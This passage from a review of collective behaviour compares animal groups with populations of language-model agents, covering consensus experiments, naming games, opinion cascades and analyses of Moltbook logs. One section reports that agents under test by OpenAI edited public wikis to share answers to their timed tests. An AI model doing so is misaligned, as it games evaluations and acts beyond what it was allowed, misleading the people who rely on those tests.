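This is direct evidence that the same push has the most lasting effect on groups of intermediate size. It is weaker evidence of a critical point, because χ combines how often a group reverses with how far it then travels. Suppose medium groups move at 4° per second and reverse in half the trials, while large groups move at 8° per second and reverse in 5%. After five seconds, a medium group that has reversed is 40° from where it would have been, and a large one is 80° away. Averaged over all trials, the differences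 are 20° for medium groups and 4° for large ones. Small groups keep changing direction, so their average difference is close to zero. Any system in which persistence rises with size while reversals become rarer can produce such a peak.

The case for a critical point is stronger because the peak comes at about the size where the unpushed motion changes from erratic to steady. The researchers' model also predicts a critical size. In a simplified form of it, a small movement grows into a steady one when the number of ants exceeds

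N = 2F/f

where f is the pull of one ant and F measures how strongly the ants resist conforming. With the values used in the simulations, F = 28 and f = 2.8, the critical size is 20, which is also where the simulated response peaked. But the researchers had raised F from 10, its value in earlier work, to allow for the jerks that the robot caused. With F = 10 and the same f, the critical size would be about 7. The match with the experiment is therefore less impressive than if they had fixed F in advance.

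The experiment tested only four group sizes, so the peak could be anywhere between 3 and 34 ants. Larger groups also carried larger rings, so load changed with group size. Testing different numbers of ants on rings of the same size would help separate the two effects.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that carrying groups in nature also typically have about 20 ants, and argue that such groups benefit from amplifying what one informed ant knows. The hinge kept the ants from taking the load home, so the experiment could not test whether the most responsive groups deliver food faster.

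### Removing the police from a macaque group

Three adult males and the top-ranking female did most of the policing in the Yerkes macaque group. In a removal experiment, researchers shut the three males in the indoor quarters for ten hours on a randomly chosen day once every two weeks for 20 weeks. The rest of the group could still see and hear the males but had little physical contact with them. Observation began two hours after each removal so that any stress from the procedure could subside. The researchers compared these days with days on which nobody interfered with the group.

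Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, found that aggression was more frequent and more intense without the males, with more biting. Friendly contact followed an average of 17% of a monkey's fights, compared with 25% on ordinary days. The monkeys also groomed and played less. These effects were surprisingly large, since fewer than a fifth of fights had been effectively policed.

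Removing three popular male monkeys from a network also removes their links, even if the other monkeys behave as before. Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, therefore compared the real removal with a virtual one, in which they deleted the males from the records of ordinary days. Suppose a female usually grooms with ten monkeys, including two of the males. The virtual removal leaves her with eight partners. If she has only six when the males are really absent, she has also lost two partners who were still in the compound.

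The monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners in the real removal than in the virtual one. They could also reach fewer others through a shared partner, and monkeys with many partners were more likely to associate with one another. The number of partners that monkeys sat in contact with did not change detectably, and the number they sat near rose slightly, if anything. The summary of the 2006 paper is therefore too broad when it describes all four networks as smaller without policing.

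The virtual removal controls for the loss of the males' own links, but the males might have mattered to the group in other ways. Flack and colleagues found that the males did not receive an unusual amount of grooming and did not connect otherwise separate parts of the networks. No other monkey took over the policing, and the removals do not seem to have set off a struggle for the males' ranks. Monkeys were no more likely to fight back when attacked, and subordinates started fewer fights with dominant monkeys than usual.

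Vets also permanently removed a low-ranking female because she was ill, and her absence had none of the harmful effects of removing the males. But she is a weak control, because she differed from the males in sex, rank and power, and because the group could not see her shut indoors. Seeing and hearing the three confined males might have unsettled the others, whatever the males' role in fights. Shutting three other adults indoors in the same way would test this.

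The experiment also cannot separate the effect of policing from the effect of having powerful males around. Flack and colleagues suggest that the males' mere presence may change how other monkeys are willing to interact. Monkeys might fight less because they expect the males to step in, which would be part of policing, or because they fear the males for other reasons. The males were visible during the removal but could not intervene, so the results fit the first explanation better. But monkeys may fear a male less when he is behind a wall, whatever their reason for fearing him.

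According to Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*, the researchers kept the removals short because longer ones might have started struggles for dominance. They left the top-ranking female in place because removing her would have disrupted the whole social structure. These choices made the results easier to interpret, but the short removals limit the results to the first hours without the males. Over weeks, others might have taken over the policing, the monkeys might have found another way to limit fights, or the group might have split.

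The removal also bears on whether the macaques' power structure is the output of a collective computation, because such an output must have consequences. The males could police because other monkeys recognised their power, and the group's behaviour changed when the policing stopped. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers removed powerful animals but did not alter the signals that give them power. A direct test would change what the monkeys believe about one another's power while keeping the same animals in the group.

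### Many events, few groups

An experiment can record many events from very few independent groups. The ant experiment included 577 pushes but only two nests, and just some of the pushes had the strength used to find the peak. The macaque experiment included 1,681 conflicts, all in one group.

Flack and colleagues compared each of 45 monkeys with itself on days with and without the males. This removes lasting differences between monkeys, but a tense afternoon can affect many of them at once. If the changes measured in different monkeys had a correlation of only 0.1, all 45 would provide about as much information as eight independent animals, by the formula for correlated errors in travelling groups. Choosing the removal days at random protects against bias from such afternoons, but there were only about ten removal days over which their effects could average out.

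The cockroach and guppy experiments did better in this respect. Halloy and colleagues tested each cockroach only once, and Landgraf and colleagues ran 86 trials with single guppies. But all the cockroaches came from the same laboratory stock, and each guppy group consisted of only one fish and a robot. Researchers cannot rerun a macaque group's summer with one thing changed, as they can with a group of AI agents, so the best check on the policing result would be to repeat the removals in other groups.

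## Consensus experiments with language-model agents

In most experiments with groups of language-model agents, each agent is a separate query to the same model. A program tells the model what other agents have chosen, asks it for a choice, records the reply and moves on to the next agent. Nothing carries over from one query to the next unless the program includes it in the prompt. Researchers therefore know everything an agent could have responded to, which they rarely know for a fish, and they can repeat any step of a run as often as they like.

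This rules out hidden cues like the flashing light that made one animal seem to follow another. But the agents still share the same model, so if it is biased toward answering yes, they will all tend to answer yes, even if they cannot see one another's replies. A group may agree because its members influence one another or because they all have the same bias. Many of these experiments also offer a choice with no right answer, so a group can agree without solving a problem.

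Researchers have tried order parameters, susceptibility, finite-size scaling and models of cascades on such groups. If each agent says yes (s = +1) or no (s = −1), the simplest order parameter is the average state:

m = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

This is 0 both for a group split into two fixed camps and for a group whose members keep changing their minds. *Physics of Agents* (2026) borrows a measure that helps to distinguish these cases from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting ways. In its standard form it is

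q = (⟨s₁⟩² + ⟨s₂⟩² + … + ⟨s_N⟩²) / N

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. Two fixed camps of equal size have m = 0 and q = 1. If every agent switches at random, both are 0.

### Separating neighbours from bias

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on a square lattice of L by L agents, with opposite edges joined so that each agent had four neighbours. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, gave it a list of its neighbours' yes-or-no states and asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili varied the sampler temperature, which controls how often a model gives a reply other than its most likely one.

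The records of these updates are enough to separate the influence of neighbours from the model's own preference. De Nobili fitted them with

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2(h + Jk)

P is the probability that the agent says yes, and k is the sum of its neighbours' states, which ranges from −4 to 4. The bias h measures the model's preference for one word, and the coupling J measures how strongly the agent follows each neighbour. The equation is exact for a standard simulation of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each atom points up or down.

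For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all say no will still say yes about 94% of the time. The group becomes almost unanimous, but it would do so even if the agents could not see one another's answers.

De Nobili found that bias also outweighed coupling in the two other models tested, and reported a ratio of bias to coupling, h/J, of about 8 for Llama. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because J is the influence of a single neighbour. Four neighbours that agree contribute 4J, or 1.4, so the bias was about twice as strong as their combined influence.

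In *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026) fitted a similar equation to people, using a year of the climate debate on Twitter to estimate bias, social influence and persistence (the tendency to keep an opinion). Unlike De Nobili's agents, Twitter users could choose whom to follow, so a high estimate of social influence could partly reflect users following people they already agreed with.

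### A critical exponent without coupling

De Nobili also looked for a critical point by calculating the susceptibility at each temperature T:

χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²)

In the two-dimensional Ising model, finite-size scaling predicts that the peak of the susceptibility χ grows with the lattice's side length L as L^(γ/ν), with γ/ν = 1.75. De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half the runs and pooled all of them to offset the language models' preference for one word.

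| Model | γ/ν | Growth of the peak when L doubles | Fitted bias and coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 2.0 times | At the lowest temperature, h ≈ 2.8 and J ≈ 0.35 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 1.75 ± 0.13 | 3.4 times | h falls from about 2.7 to near 0 by T = 0.3; J ≈ 0 throughout |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 4.0 times | h starts at about 1.3 and falls slowly; J ≈ 0.1 to 0.2, with large uncertainty |

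Phi-4 Mini matched the Ising exponent, but the match is not evidence of a critical point. In a magnet, the peak grows with lattice size because atoms influence their neighbours and form larger patches. Phi-4 Mini's coupling was close to zero, so its agents could not form such patches. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence. The model's bias disappears over a narrow range of temperatures, which produces a sharp peak, and the four lattices used for the fit were only 10 to 24 agents wide.

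This is a good reason to reject criticality, but it probably doesn't fully explain the exponent. If the agents were independent and had the same fixed bias, χ would be equal on every lattice, however steeply the bias fell with temperature. Something must have made χ grow, such as weak coupling that the fit missed or a difference between runs that affected every agent in a run.

Mistral's results suggest that differences between runs contribute to the growth of χ. Its average state was close to 1 in the ordinary runs but about −0.5 in the swapped ones, so |m| was about 1 in half the pooled data and 0.5 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0625. If this gap stays the same on larger lattices, χ will grow in proportion to the number of agents, as observed. On a lattice of 35 by 35 agents at T = 1.2, χ would be about 64, not far from the measured peak of about 80. Ordinary random fluctuations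 would not make χ grow, although De Nobili attributes the growth to them.

De Nobili tested three small models with a minimal prompt, and reports that changing the prompt can dramatically alter the balance between bias and coupling. The low coupling may therefore not apply to larger models or to agents that exchange arguments. The lattice experiment also doesn't measure whether a group answers questions well, because no reply to "What state would you like to have?" can be wrong.

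### Following the majority

Other models follow their companions much more strongly when nothing favours either option. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions at random. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose again. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

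P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the average opinion and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. This is equivalent to ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2βm, so it is the lattice equation with no bias and with the group's average in place of the four neighbours.

A majority tends to grow if β is above 1. When the group is almost evenly split, the expected state of an agent that chooses again is about βm. With β = 2 and a lead of m = 0.02, the expected state is about 0.04, which pulls the average further from zero.

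Full agreement requires a stronger majority force. In a unanimous group, each agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of choosing the other opinion, so N agents will produce about Ne^(−2β) dissenters. This is below one when

β > (ln N)/2

The threshold for β rises from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so there is a critical group size above which agreement takes impractically long. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The models counted items in longer lists about as well as in shorter ones, so miscounting probably does not explain the decline in β.

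They compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships a human can maintain, and suggest that the limit rises with a model's general ability. The comparison with people is loose, since reading a list of labels is very different from maintaining 200 relationships. The trend across models is based on only a handful, which newer models have since replaced.

Neither opinion is better, so these groups have no correct answer to agree on. Agreement can still be useful, as it is for a swarm choosing between identical nest boxes. But if one option were better, a strong majority force could be harmful, because the group would quickly settle on whichever option took an early lead.

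### Naming games and committed minorities

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and no agent sees the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), a program repeatedly picked two agents, and each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

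Groups of 24 agents usually agreed on one letter out of ten. With three of the four models, they did so within about 15 rounds of 24 encounters each. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents with no memory chose almost evenly among the letters.

Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in games with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half. By their third encounter, they chose it 56% of the time. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing to match both times, chose Q next in only 45% of cases.

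Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased when its members are not, but the members were unbiased only when they had no memory. Each agent already responded asymmetrically to certain histories, and the interactions made those histories common. Testing one agent with the same histories could reveal the bias.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the losing letter, much as Halloy and colleagues added robots with a fixed preference to groups of cockroaches. The proportion of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on both the model and the letter, and ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. In some Llama 3.1 groups, the convention collapsed without any committed agents because the model was so strongly biased toward the other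 letter.

### Group size and reversals

Running a model for every choice limits the size of the group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities in simulations. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters has 1,365 possible memories. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

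For the pair "White" and "African", simulated groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and essentially always with 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although single agents from all four models had almost the same preferences.

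Chance matters less in larger groups. In a group of three, one lucky match can decide the word for everyone. In a very large group, chance differences between encounters average out, and the fraction xₖ of agents with memory k follows

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum counts agents arriving at memory k, and the first term counts those leaving it. This equation always gives the same result from the same starting point. The group size at which outcomes became predictable ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

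Flint and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for these differences between one agent's initial choice and the group's final one. The differences are not errors, since the game rewards either word equally. But the results show that a test of one agent, or of ten, may not predict what a thousand will do, and that a more predictable outcome is not necessarily more accurate.

### Who interacts with whom

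In the naming games above, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, applied the same measured responses to networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agreement took up to 12 times longer on sparse networks, but the same word usually won. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the winner depended on the network in only two. In one of these, GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in large groups where any agent could meet any other, but on "he" in every run with 100,000 agents that each had four fixed neighbours.

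Repeated contact between the same agents can also make agreement possible. Agents running the Llama language model had to choose between "young" and "old". They never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. When the neighbours were reshuffled before every encounter, the agents again failed to agree. They still had four neighbours at a time, so this is good evidence that lasting contact, rather than the small number of neighbours, made agreement possible.

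The position of committed agents mattered much more than the shape of the network. On the most uneven network, the median proportion of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they were in the least-connected ones. The pairing rule gave an agent with k neighbours an average of 2k/⟨k⟩ encounters per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours. On this network, that was about 13 encounters for the best-connected agents and one for the least-connected, so committed agents in well-connected positions showed their word to others far more often.

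In golden shiners, by contrast, central fish were not especially influential, and each fish seemed to respond to the fraction of its neighbours that had startled. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether language-model agents respond to the number or the fraction of their contacts that have shared a post. They told each Mistral 7B agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too.

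The agents followed neither rule exactly. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had done so, an agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The wording mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it 82% of the time if it favoured gun rights, but no more than 23% of the time if it was any of the other three posts.

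An agent chooses again whenever another contact shares the post. If f(m, k) is the probability that it shares when m of its k contacts have done so, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)][1 − f(2, k)] … [1 − f(m, k)]

If each decision has a 10% chance of success, for example, five decisions give a 41% chance of at least one success. Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities to predict cascades among 1,000 agents, including how many initial sharers were needed for a post to reach most of the network. Predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were much worse. On the most uneven networks, their average error in the final number of sharers was 17% to 38% of the group.

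Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the accurate predictions are to be expected, because each agent responded only to the post and the two numbers in its prompt. Agents that remember earlier discussions or write their own messages would be harder to predict. The cascades also show only how opinions spread, and don't test whether a group can tell a true post from a false one.

### Groups that can be wrong

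In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) asked agents whether a claim about climate change was true, a question with a right answer. Each run had 32 agents and eight rounds. In each round, the agents read some of one another's messages and judged the claim again.

Fukushima assigned the agents' initial answers instead of letting them answer freely. El and colleagues had let the initial answers vary in an earlier set of 6,400 group discussions. Groups that started mostly right tended to finish right, but easy questions can produce this pattern even if discussion makes no difference. When Fukushima compared groups that had discussed the same question, the relationship between starting and finishing right was much weaker.

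From 31,824 separate queries to Llama 3.1 8B, Fukushima estimated how one agent responds to its messages. In simplified form,

ln[P/(1 − P)] = h + al − b(k − l)

P is the probability that the agent chooses the correct answer after reading k messages, of which l support that answer. The bias h depends on the claim's wording, and the weights a and b shrink as the number of messages grows. Fukushima predicted from the fit that groups would stop settling on the wrong answer if agents read, on average, fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages.

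Fukushima registered this prediction in advance, and it failed. Across 1,414 runs, groups usually settled on the wrong answer. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the correct answer, it won in only 28% to 45% of runs.

The main reason was that the bias averaged 0.94 in the claims used to measure the agents' responses, but was only 0.16 to 0.55 in the four claims the groups discussed. With 12 messages, a was 0.23 and b was 0.39. If the messages were evenly split, an agent would choose the correct answer about half the time with a bias of 0.94, but only 31% to 40% of the time with the lower biases. Eight rounds were also too few to test the exact threshold, because groups change slowly near it.

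The four claims were false, so the correct answer was to deny them. When Fukushima reversed the claims to make them true, groups started to get them right. The groups had been agreeing with whatever a claim asserted. Like the ant colony that always goes left, a group that affirms every claim will be right half the time if half the claims are true, but its answers will carry 0 bits of information about which ones are true.

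Qwen3 8B did not have this bias towards assertions. For this model, the method correctly predicted whether a group could reach a right answer, a wrong one or either in 15 of 16 further combinations of claim and reading limit. For one claim, groups agreed on the correct answer even when only 12 of the 32 agents started with it, so discussion corrected a wrong majority. For another claim, more than about 22 agents usually had to start with the correct answer for the group to agree on it, and discussion overturned smaller correct majorities. Fukushima did not find the bias in single queries to Llama 3.3 70B, but did not test groups of that model.

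These groups pass more of the tests for collective computation than the others, because their output can be wrong and depends on interaction. But the agents started with assigned answers and read one another's messages instead of gathering evidence about the climate, so the experiment tests how a group aggregates information, not how the group accumulates it.

*LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence* reports that one model, simulating a conference of experts, solved a mathematical problem it had not solved when asked directly. The entropy of the transitions in the experts' discussion fell from 2.27 bits while they were checking the work to 0.25 bits when they agreed, equivalent to going from nearly five equally likely next steps to little more than one. This fall shows that the discussion became predictable, but a group that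 had settled on a wrong proof could show the same fall. Since one model wrote all the parts, asking it to work alone at the same length would be a useful control.

### How much do copies of one model add?

As with travelling animals, averaging the answers of several copies of a model reduces the random errors from sampling, but not the errors that the copies share. Suppose a model's estimates have a typical shared error of 20% and a typical random error of 15%. One estimate is typically wrong by 25%, the average of ten copies by 20.6% and the average of a hundred by 20.1%. Averaging any number of copies reduces the error no more than averaging about 1.6 fully independent estimates would.

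Averaging different models can be more accurate than averaging copies of one model if the errors that copies share differ from model to model. With many copies of each of three such models, the typical error would be 11.5% if the models' errors were independent, but 16.3% if they had a correlation of 0.5. Models trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, so their errors may not be independent.

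De Nobili similarly concludes from the lattice that copies which agree because of a shared bias provide no more evidence than one agent asked repeatedly. De Nobili also argues that agreement becomes informative once coupling is at least as strong as bias, but this does not follow. Agents with strong coupling and no bias will agree on whichever answer happens to take the lead, so their consensus carries no information about which answer is right. Agents can spread a good answer by copying each other, but they need another source of evidence that it is good.

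Researchers could measure how much a group adds by asking each agent many questions with known answers, first alone and then in the group. The agents' separate answers would show how often they make the same mistakes. Comparing the group's answers with a simple vote among the separate answers would show whether discussion helps.

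## How records of AI agents differ from records of animals

In the consensus experiments, researchers chose the agents, wrote the prompts and stored every reply. Agents that people release onto the internet leave a messier record. The main public example is Moltbook, a social platform that opened in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, but its members are supposed to be AI agents, which post, comment, reply to comments and vote.

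Records of AI agents differ from records of animals in six ways that affect what researchers can infer from them, although a log of AI agents resembles a video of a fish school, with an account in place of each fish.

| | Fish track | Agent log |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | One body | An account, a model, a set of instructions or the person behind them |
| Timing | Depends on how fast a fish reacts | Often depends on a schedule |
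| What a member could perceive | Estimated from positions and eyes | Known exactly if the log includes the agent's inputs |
| Common causes | Light, noise, tank walls | The same model, instructions or news |
| Stability of members | The same fish throughout a trial | Models, instructions and accounts can change |
| Independence of the record | Fish cannot alter the video | Agents or their owners may be able to alter the log |

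### How many agents are there?

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed Moltbook from its launch to 6 October 2026. Their data contain 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments from 184,909 active accounts. Moltbook had reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, so the data include posts or comments from only about 12% of them. The security company Wiz estimated that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts, an average of 88 accounts per person.

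Even the number of active accounts probably overstates the number of independent members, because one person can give many accounts the same model and similar instructions. If the behaviour of one person's 88 accounts had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as nine independent accounts. Wiz's estimate covers all registered accounts, so it can't be used to determine how many people were behind the active ones.

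A fish keeps the same body and brain, but much of what makes a Moltbook agent distinctive is in text files. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and what it carries over between sessions. If the owner rewrites these files or switches to another model, the account may behave quite differently under the same name.

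A few accounts can also dominate the totals. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam bots had flooded 0.8% of posts, and that these posts held about half of all stored comments. They excluded these posts from their analysis.

### Clocks instead of reaction times

When one pigeon turns a fraction of a second after another, the delay may reflect how quickly it responds. A Moltbook agent usually does nothing until a scheduled "heartbeat" prompts it to check the platform. For example, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its agents to wake every 20 minutes. If one agent woke on the hour and another five minutes later, the second would seem to follow the first even if it ignored everything the first wrote.

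Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the heartbeat to look for human involvement. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Li classified the 15.3% of accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous.

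An automated agent can easily miss the cut-off for autonomy, which is a CoV below 0.5. If it wakes on a fixed schedule but posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p) on average over a long record, so it meets the cut-off only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. A single long gap can raise the CoV even more. If an agent posts every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours among 20 intervals, its CoV is about 1.45, high enough to count as human-influenced. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during Li's study, so the classification depends on how the calculation treats that gap.

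*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but argues that irregular posting does not prove a person was involved. An agent may post irregularly because it responds to mentions, retries after reaching a usage limit or stops when its owner's laptop is turned off. Li tried to validate the classification by looking at which accounts returned after the shutdown. But the paper reports both that human-influenced accounts returned first and that automated ones resumed before people re-engaged, so the shutdown provides little support for the classification.

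Timing can also make coordinated accounts seem to influence one another. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. A script that controlled all four accounts would produce this pattern, but it could look like a rapid cascade.

### Reply trees that only look critical

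Moltbook records which post or comment each comment answers, whereas researchers who study startled fish have to infer which fish alarmed which. The comments under a post therefore form a tree. De Marzo and colleagues measured each tree's depth d, the longest chain of replies, and its width w, the largest number of comments at any one level.

In a critical branching process, where each comment triggers one reply on average, the depth and width of large trees both grow as the square root of the number of comments, n. Their product is then proportional to n. The Moltbook trees seemed to fit this, because

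d/√n ∝ (w/√n)^(−0.97)

which is very close to saying that dw is proportional to n. But the product would also be proportional to n if depth stayed constant and width grew in proportion to n.

De Marzo and colleagues therefore tested depth and width separately. Depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, where n is the number of comments. In a critical process, four times as many comments would double both. With these exponents, the tree becomes only 15% deeper but 4.6 times as wide. The typical discussion was three levels deep. Most discussions grew because more agents answered the original post, rather than through long chains of replies.

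This is strong evidence against a critical branching process in ordinary discussions. The evidence is weaker for the largest ones, because the analysis of tree shapes left out posts with 100 or more comments, which held about 62% of all comments. The width exponent also can't hold indefinitely, since a tree cannot be wider than its number of comments.

### What an agent could have read

Moltbook's public data do not include what each agent had read before it wrote. Records from several small German wikis come closer. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit these wikis, and used them to share questions and answers from their timed tests. The wikis had stored the text of each page after every edit, so *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) could reconstruct what was visible to an agent when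 it wrote.

They studied 17 cases in which two ways of writing the same thing competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, the probability that an agent writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

μ_A is the probability of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the probability of writing B when it contains only A. Both reflect the model's own tendencies, and the slope reflects how strongly its writing depends on the page. Their sum averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals. Changing a page from all B to all A would therefore raise the probability of A by 91 percentage points for a typical coined name and 72 for a typical habit.

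Agents that edited the same page were often working on similar questions, so the task may explain some of the resemblance. That explanation is less plausible for the coined names, because agents are unlikely to invent the same name independently. In 348 cases, the page and the most recent uses of a convention favoured different forms, and agents followed the page in 72% of these cases.

The wiki also let agents influence others they never met. Each agent worked for only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, but its pages typically lasted about two weeks. A startled fish, by contrast, can alarm only the fish that are present.

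### Exposure is not influence

An agent may receive a message without using it, just as a fish may have a neighbour in view without responding to it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two networks. In the exposure graph, a link runs from agent j to agent i if i has received a message from j. The realised-influence graph keeps only the links where j's message affects i, each weighted by the strength of the effect.

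Their model derives the second graph from the first. It gives each source a score s_ij, which is agent i's exposure to j multiplied by j's standing in the network. The influence of j on i is then

C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σₖ s_ik^(1/β)

where β is the width of an agent's attention. Suppose an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, these are also their shares of influence. With β = 0.3, the shares become about 81%, 15% and 4%, so the agent mostly follows one source. With β = 3, they are much more even, at 39%, 33% and 29%.

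If attention is narrow enough and one source dominates, the model predicts that the group's estimate will be no more accurate than the average of eight independent agents, however large the group is. Wide attention solves this only if agents have similar numbers of links. For agents with d₁, d₂ and so on two-way links, the equivalent number of independent agents approaches

(Σdᵢ)² / Σdᵢ²

In a group where 99 agents are each linked only to the same central agent, this is 198²/9,900, or about four.

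Liu and colleagues calculated this influence graph rather than observing it in the agents' behaviour, then showed each agent only the sources that made up most of its calculated influence. Their experiments can help test the effects of narrow or wide attention, but they do not establish that agents naturally distribute their attention this way.

Researchers can measure influence more directly if they have an agent's logged input and the same version of its model. They can run the model repeatedly with and without one message and compare its choices. If the agent chooses option A in 80 of 100 runs with the message and 50 of 100 without it, the message has a large effect. Researchers can't run this test on a fish, because they can't return it to the moment before it turned and remove one of its neighbours.

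Researchers studying Moltbook usually have to rely on indirect comparisons. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' posts became more similar to a post they had commented on. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before its comment with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and did the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Commenting on a post made almost no difference to how similar the agent's later posts were to it.

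The wiki agents copied readily, but this does not contradict the Moltbook result. De Marzo and colleagues measured how agents wrote on a page that was in their input, while Li and colleagues measured lasting change across many later posts. A message may strongly influence an agent's next reply but have no effect once it is no longer in the agent's input.

### Shared models and changing members

Two fish may act alike because they react to the same light, but each has its own brain. Agents can agree without influencing one another because they run on the same model, as in the consensus experiments. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, 2026) asked groups of 48 agents whether statements about medicines were correct. When all the agents had the same model and role, they received identical first messages and started with identical beliefs.

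To separate influence from such common causes, Savcisens and colleagues measured how far an agent's neighbours moved in the direction of its most recent belief change, then subtracted the same measure for randomly chosen agents that were not its neighbours. This removes drift across the whole group, but it would not remove a cause that affected only one neighbourhood.

Researchers could also read each agent's belief from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. By contrast, to estimate a fish's probability of turning left, they have to watch many turns, during which the fish may tire or learn.

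Agents can change too, sometimes more abruptly than animals. A company may update the underlying model, and an owner may edit the agent's instructions. Membership also changes. Moltbook's weekly active accounts peaked at nearly 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%. A difference between February and August could come from agents adapting to one another, from new models or from most of the early accounts leaving.

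Comparisons with shuffled data, which researchers also use for animals, run into problems when agents learn during a recording, as the title of *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates. If two isolated agents both improve at the same game, shuffling one agent's scores removes its upward trend, much as shuffling removes the rhythm of two fish that turn in the same pattern. The agents will then seem related, although neither affected the other.

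Changes to models also make it harder to rerun an experiment exactly. Researchers can do so years later if they have kept the model, the inputs and the random settings, but not if a company has withdrawn the model. Rerunning a day on Moltbook would require the models, files and memories of thousands of agents with different owners.

### Choosing who observes whom

With agents, researchers can also choose the whole network. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play six games of 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past actions. Agents could not exchange messages or see one another's payoffs.

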